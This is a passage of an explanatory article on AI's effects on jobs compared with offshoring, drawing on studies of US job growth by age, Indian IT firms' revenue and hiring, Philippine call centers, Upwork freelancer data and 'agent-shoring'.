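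AI has mostly affected people trying to get hired, while offshoring seems to have affected existing employees more directly. Some had to train their replacements, and Liu and Trefler found that service imports pushed others into lower-paid occupations.

The way each change happens may explain the difference. A company that offshored a project moved the work all at once and no longer needed the team that had done it. A team that starts using AI gets more done, and the company may then leave the next vacancy open, which avoids severance pay. If so, layoffs could still follow when AI can do a whole job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI.

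### Ozimek's test, with AI exposure

Ozimek compared Blinder's scores with ten years of job growth. Ten years of data after ChatGPT's release will not be available until late 2032, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues have already made a similar comparison over a shorter period. They measured job growth in more than 600 occupations and compared the group most exposed to AI with the least exposed, separately for each age group.

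| Age | Gap in job growth | Gap after allowing for education |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 points | −9.1 points |
| 26–30 | −4.8 points | −4.5 points |
| 31–34 | −1.4 points | −1.5 points |
| 35–40 | +0.1 points | +1.3 points |
| 41–49 | +3.1 points | 0.0 points |
| 50 and over | −0.9 points | −2.9 points |

Only the two gaps for the youngest group are statistically significant, and the smaller one is significant only at a looser threshold than usual. For workers over 30, the margin of error is about 6 points either way before the adjustment for education. A test that combined all ages, as Ozimek's did, would probably show no relationship between AI exposure and job growth.

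Studies mostly agree that AI's effect on total employment has been muted so far. Broady and colleagues found that employment and wages both grew between 2019 and 2024 in the occupations where AI is most applicable, according to Microsoft's scores. Jobs that Frey and Osborne had rated at high or moderate risk of automation did worse than low-risk jobs, although their wages also rose. The ECB's *AI and the US Labour Market* also describes muted effects on total employment, but growing evidence of harm to junior workers in exposed occupations.

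The result may depend on how researchers define exposure. US jobs at high risk of substitution by AI declined between 2019 and 2025 while lower-risk jobs grew, according to an account of ECB research in The Cryptonomist (2026). A broad measure such as Microsoft's also includes jobs in which AI makes workers more useful, and growth in those jobs can hide losses elsewhere. The end date also matters, because the study by Broady and colleagues stops in 2024 and the gap among young workers has widened since.

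A test of total employment could still find an effect later, even if layoffs don't rise. The people who did not get exposed jobs at 23 will be in their late twenties by 2030. If they have not caught up by then, the gap will appear among 26- to 30-year-olds and cover a larger share of the workforce each year. If they have caught up, or if employers start hiring beginners again, the gap will close or stay confined to the youngest group.

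## Is AI replacing work that had been sent abroad?

AI has not replaced offshore work on a large scale so far. India's technology industry and the Philippines' call centers still employ more people each year. But their revenue is growing faster than their staff, clients want lower prices for routine work, and Indian firms hire far fewer graduates than they did in 2022. Weak demand explains part of this, and nobody has cleanly separated its effect from that of AI.

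### Would offshored work go first?

A company that offshores a task has to describe it in writing, separate it from the rest of the business and agree on a price. These steps also make the task easier to automate. The company can give the same instructions to an AI agent, check the results the way it already does, and use the contract price to estimate how much it could save. It can also let the contract expire without paying severance.

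Under Development, a newsletter on economic growth in poorer countries, argues that digital work is easy both to offshore and to automate when its outputs are clear and its quality can be checked. Investors seemed to agree in February 2024, when the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats. The world's largest call center company lost over a quarter of its market value that morning.

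However, AI saves less on work that has already moved abroad, so companies have less financial reason to automate it. In the earlier example, a 1,000-hour program cost $100,000 to write in Seattle, $50,000 with programmers in Hyderabad, and $33,000 with AI in the second year. Switching to AI would save $67,000 if the work was still in Seattle but only $17,000 if it had already moved to Hyderabad.

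Lower-paid workers may also gain more from AI than higher-paid ones. In a study of about 5,000 customer service agents, an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15 percent on average. *Under Development* reports that the gain was 34 percent for the newest workers and close to zero for the most skilled.

Suppose a new agent in Manila costs $10 an hour and solves two problems an hour, while an experienced American agent costs $30 and solves three. Each problem costs $5 in Manila and $10 in the United States. If the AI assistant lets the new agent solve 34 percent more problems an hour and doesn't help the American, the cost per problem in Manila falls to $3.73 and offshoring becomes more attractive.

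*Under Development* argues that this advantage probably won't last, because the cost of running AI keeps falling and wages don't. If that cost fell 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye measured, a problem that an AI agent solves for $20 today would cost $1.54 to solve in a year. Human workers would then keep only the problems that AI can't solve reliably, since the price of AI would limit what they could earn on the rest.

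### India's service firms

Nasscom, the Indian tech industry's trade association, estimated in *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) that the industry's revenue grew 6.1 percent to $315 billion in the year to March 2026, while its workforce grew 2.3 percent. That is about 135,000 more jobs, compared with 133,000 the year before, according to Business Standard.

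Revenue per worker therefore rose by about 3.7 percent. Higher prices or a shift toward better-paid work could account for a rise of that size without AI.

The largest service firms did worse than the industry. Their revenue figures in the table exclude the effect of exchange rates.

| | Revenue, year to March 2026 | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Whole industry | +6.1% (in dollars) | +2.3% |
| HCLTech | +3.9% | No growth in about two years |
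| Infosys | +3.1% | About 13,000 more in nine months |
| Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) | −2.4% | −3.9% |

TCS, the largest of them, had 23,460 fewer employees in March 2026 than a year earlier, as Zee Business' *TCS Q4FY26 Results* reports. It had laid off nearly 20,000 people. The company's accounts suggest that this is not a clear case of AI shrinking an offshore workforce. TCS (2026) reports that revenue from customers in India fell 28.6 percent, while revenue from North America rose 0.2 percent. India had supplied 8.6 percent of TCS's revenue, so the fall there reduced total revenue by about 2.5 percent, which accounts for the whole decline. Sales to the rest of the world were flat. AI may have helped to keep them from growing, but foreign clients did not cut their overall spending with TCS.

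Hiring has since recovered a little. The five largest firms added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The TCS layoffs held down the 2025 figure.

According to Under Development, India's top IT firms hired around 600,000 graduates in the year to March 2022 and 120,000 in the year to March 2025. The share of workers under 30 fell from 60 to 51 percent in three years. Over-hiring probably explains more of the fall in graduate hiring than AI does, because the year to March 2022 was the peak of the pandemic boom and most of the fall came before companies were using coding agents widely. For the year to March 2027, TCS expects to hire 25,000 graduates and Infosys 20,000.

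Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that layoffs now exceed replacement hiring, especially among people with five to twelve years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support. AI has reduced the labor these routine jobs require. In the American payroll data, by contrast, the youngest workers have fared worst. One possible reason is that an Indian graduate with AI tools costs much less than a tester with ten years' experience.

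Nasscom names offices owned by multinationals, known as global capability centers, as one of the industry's main sources of growth. Some service firms help clients set them up. TCS, for example, reported a five-year contract with an American retail and pharmacy chain that includes such centers. When a client moves work from an Indian supplier to its own office in India, the supplier needs fewer people, but the number of jobs in India may not fall. Falling headcount at a supplier is therefore weak evidence that AI has taken the work.

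### Lower prices or weaker demand?

The best evidence of AI's effect on Indian firms is the price of their contracts. Kashish, who writes about earnings calls for the Indian broker Zerodha, collected what executives told investors over the year. HCLTech's chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, estimated that a contract once worth $100 million would now bring in perhaps $80 million. At that price, the company would have to sign 25 percent more contracts to book the same total. Its bookings for the year were flat, at $9.3 billion.

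Infosys's finance chief expected suppliers to pass most of their productivity gains back to clients, but also told investors that AI work commanded higher prices and that pricing had driven most of the company's growth. Both can be true if old contracts are getting cheaper while new kinds of work sell for more.

At Infosys, too, revenue from AI work grew while revenue from other work fell. *Infosys Q2 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026) reports that AI work rose from 8.2 percent of revenue in the quarter ending June 2026 to 10.5 percent in the quarter ending September. Total revenue rose 1.2 percent. For every $100 of total revenue in the June quarter, other work brought in $91.80. In the September quarter it brought in 0.895 × $101.20 = $90.57, about 1.3 percent less. Some of the drop may come from relabeling, since companies decide for themselves what counts as AI revenue.

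Vijayakumar also gave investors an industry-wide forecast in the *HCL Technologies Limited Q4 & Annual FY'26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026).

| Kind of work | Share of industry today | Expected growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Routine development, operations and customer support | 40% | −3% to −5% |
| Data, security and cloud services | 55% | About 10% |
| Work that exists because of AI, such as building AI data centers | 5% | 30% |

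Together these rates imply that the industry would grow by about 5 percent a year, even though the company expects AI to shrink the services that make up 40 percent of its market. The forecast is not quite consistent, because Vijayakumar expected AI work to exceed 20 percent of the market in five years, but at these growth rates it would reach only about 13 percent.

In its guidance, HCLTech expected AI to reduce its revenue by 2 to 3 percent a year. Separately, it expected spending cuts by two struggling American clients to take about half a point off growth. It forecast total growth of 1 to 4 percent, depending mostly on whether clients resumed optional projects and how far those two clients cut back. The uncertainty about demand is therefore about as large as the expected effect of AI. These are management's estimates, and managers may prefer to blame lost sales on new technology.

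Other accounts also point to both AI and other causes. Median growth among India's large firms was only about 0.35 percent in the quarter to June, and *Indian IT Sector Growth Muted Amid AI Deflation, Geopolitics* (2026) attributes this to price pressure from AI and to the conflict in the Middle East. The brokerage Motilal Oswal, quoted in Deccan Herald, concluded that AI was reducing the value of Infosys's existing contracts but that part of the pressure came from competition in a weak market.

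### Call centers in the Philippines

The Philippine industry that sells call center and other office services to foreign companies employed 1.9 million people in 2025 and earned $40 billion. Contact centers added about 60,000 workers, according to economist J.C. Punongbayan's Straits Times column *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). But the industry's job growth is slowing, from 135,000 jobs added in 2023 to 120,000 in 2024 and 80,000 in 2025, according to Under Development.

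IBPAP (2026), the industry's association, now expects 1.85 to 2.14 million workers in 2028. In 2022 it had aimed for 2.5 million. BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines' IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026) attributes the cut to rapid adoption of AI and stronger foreign competition. Punongbayan argues that the cut partly corrected an unrealistic goal, because reaching 2.5 million would have required growth of about 9.6 percent a year. Reaching the top of the new range requires about 4 percent, close to the 3.7 percent he reports for 2025.

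IBPAP describes the change as a shift "from capacity to capability", in which each worker produces more value, but revenue per worker doesn't fit that description.

| | Revenue | Workers | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $40 billion | 1.90 million | $21,100 |
| 2028, old target | $59 billion | 2.50 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, new upper estimate | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 |
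| 2028, new lower estimate | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | $23,400 |

Since ChatGPT came out, IBPAP has cut its 2028 forecasts of industry revenue and jobs by about the same proportion, so its forecast of revenue per worker has barely changed. Weaker demand or foreign competition would produce this pattern, but so could AI if clients automated some calls themselves. Revenue per worker would also stay the same if AI let each worker handle 25 percent more calls while competition cut the price per call by 20 percent.

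The employment total may also include people who have no work. Philippine law lets employers suspend staff for up to six months without formally dismissing them, a practice the industry calls "floating status" (Ammachchi, 2026, *The Philippine Paradox*). The American call center company TTEC allegedly did this to at least 1,500 people. Former employees told the labor department that Verizon, a client, had ended its contract. Neither a suspension nor a lost contract shows that AI took over the calls, and new centers have opened in the same period.

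American politics is another reason for caution. Punongbayan notes that a bill in Congress and proposals from the US communications regulator would discourage companies from sending calls abroad. Clients may postpone expansion in the Philippines even before any rule takes effect, and that delay would affect the job figures in much the same way as automation.

### What clients pay for on Upwork

Freelance markets may show the effects of AI earlier, because a client makes a new decision for every job. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied whether AI had changed how much skill and price matter when clients choose a freelancer. They followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork who had won at least one contract in 2022, using data on 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026.

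The researchers first built a model for each quarter to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win. The models used freelancers' descriptions of themselves, their education and work history, their reputation on the site, and their hourly rate. A language model turned the written parts of each profile into numbers.

They then used Shapley values to measure how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction. This method adds the four kinds to the model in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction. For example, if the average freelancer wins two contracts and the model predicts three for a particular translator, the method might attribute 0.4 of the extra contract to reputation, 0.3 to self-description, 0.2 to education and work history, and 0.1 to the hourly rate.

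Finally, they compared how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in categories more and less exposed to AI. They measured exposure with a version of the Eloundou ratings that counts only tasks a language model can speed up on its own. The table compares translation, the most exposed category, with one that has no exposure.

| | Whole period after ChatGPT | April 2025–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
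| Contracts won | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of skill and reputation | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

These effects are for highly exposed work. The average freelancer's category has an exposure score of 0.25, compared with 0.8 for translation. A score of 0.25 implies a fall in contracts of only about 2 percent.

Part of the result is automatic because the four contributions add up to predicted demand, so when predicted demand falls, at least one of them must fall too. The rise in the contribution of price is more informative because it happened while predicted demand was falling.

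Siddiq and Zhang found that work moved toward cheaper freelancers. It would have moved toward expensive ones if price had become more important because clients took a high rate as a sign of quality. Higher-priced freelancers had an advantage in contracts over lower-priced ones. In the final year, that advantage shrank by about 8 percent more in the most exposed category than in an unexposed one. Over the whole period, the difference was about 3 percent and not statistically significant. The advantage of freelancers with strong profiles also shrank, by about 10 percent in the final year.

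These results suggest both gains and losses for workers in poorer countries. Indian freelancers charge much less than Americans, so they should gain when clients care more about price. But they would be competing for fewer contracts, and a good reputation would do less to set them apart. The study uses a freelancer's country only as one detail of the profile and doesn't report results by country, so it doesn't show whether work moved abroad.

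Siddiq and Zhang also saw each profile only as it stood in March 2026, so some details may have changed since clients made their choices. Their data exclude people who had closed their accounts by then. If AI drove many of them off the site, the true fall in demand was larger than they measured.

### Are agents taking the place of offshore teams?

Some software managers think AI agents are replacing offshore work, and a few call this "agent-shoring". Lexi Reese, who runs the AI monitoring company Lanai, said in LeadDev's *Is "agent-shoring" the end of software team offshoring?* (2026) that agents were cheaper than traditional offshore work. Lanai benefits when businesses use more AI.

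Patrick Husting, a developer with 15 years' experience of hiring offshore programmers, told LeadDev that AI "completely gets rid of offshore". He had just turned away a programmer he had worked with for ten years, who replied that AI had replaced him. But one of Husting's main examples was a job he would not have hired anyone to do. He used AI to move an app for horse riders to a new software framework, which he would otherwise have put off for years because the app earned too little to pay somebody offshore.

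AI has also created some offshore work. Sam Clemens, a founder of the software company Reprise, hired a team in Ukraine and Poland to build an AI system because the team had already built similar ones for other clients.

Hiring records are better evidence than these accounts. Deel, which handles international employment, has seen general developer and engineer roles offshore decrease, according to its economist Lauren Thomas. Total software jobs were still growing, but the share going abroad was flat or falling. Thomas found more demand for AI engineers abroad, though they were still a very small part of the total. Deel's figures cover its own customers, but Revelio's also suggest that offshoring has slowed since 2022.

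Agents therefore seem to be taking some small contracts and slowing new hiring, but not yet replacing large teams. If they were replacing teams on a large scale, India's total technology workforce would probably be shrinking.

Job losses could still come later, because large contracts run for years. TCS announced several five-year agreements in early 2026. A client halfway through such a contract may gain little from needing fewer people until it can negotiate a lower price. Offshore jobs may therefore disappear in steps as contracts come up for renewal, even if AI improves steadily.

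### What American data would miss

Offshoring can also hide the effect of AI in American job figures. Suppose 1,000 people write code for American companies, 700 at home and 300 abroad, roughly the split that Dossani and Kenney estimated for 2005. AI then lets the companies do the same work with 800 people. The effect on American jobs depends on where the companies cut the other 200 jobs.

| Where companies cut | Jobs in the US | Jobs abroad | Change in US jobs |
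|---|---|---|---|
| Only abroad | 700 | 100 | 0% |
| In proportion | 560 | 240 | −20% |
| Only in the US | 500 | 300 | −29% |

AI removes a fifth of the jobs in every case, but a study of American employment would show anything from no effect to a loss of nearly 30 percent, depending on where companies cut. If they cut only abroad, a test like Ozimek's would show no effect. The error would be largest in occupations that companies had already offshored heavily, because those have the most foreign jobs to lose first. If an occupation had no workers abroad, its whole loss would appear in American data.

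Domestic employment would not necessarily stay stable. Once the remaining 100 foreign jobs were gone, any further cuts would fall on Americans, and a trend line drawn from the earlier years would not predict those cuts.

The error can also run the other way. If AI makes Indian engineers more productive, companies may move American jobs to India. American data alone would then make the whole loss look like an effect of AI, even though some of the jobs still existed in India. The gap of about 2 points between exposed jobs and all jobs in the previous section could therefore be too large or too small.

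Indian employment gives a rough idea of how much American figures could be missing. If India's technology workforce of 5.8 million had grown as fast as revenue in the year to March 2026, it would have added about 220,000 more jobs than it did. That is more than the number of computer programmers still employed in the United States, by the government's main count. But 220,000 is an upper limit on the jobs AI prevented, because rising prices and the reversal of earlier over-hiring also raise revenue per worker. Many of India's technology workers also serve clients outside the United States.

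A better test would follow the same companies' employees at home and abroad. Revelio's profile data already cover both, but its published comparison stops in 2024 and groups jobs by how well they suit remote work rather than by AI exposure.
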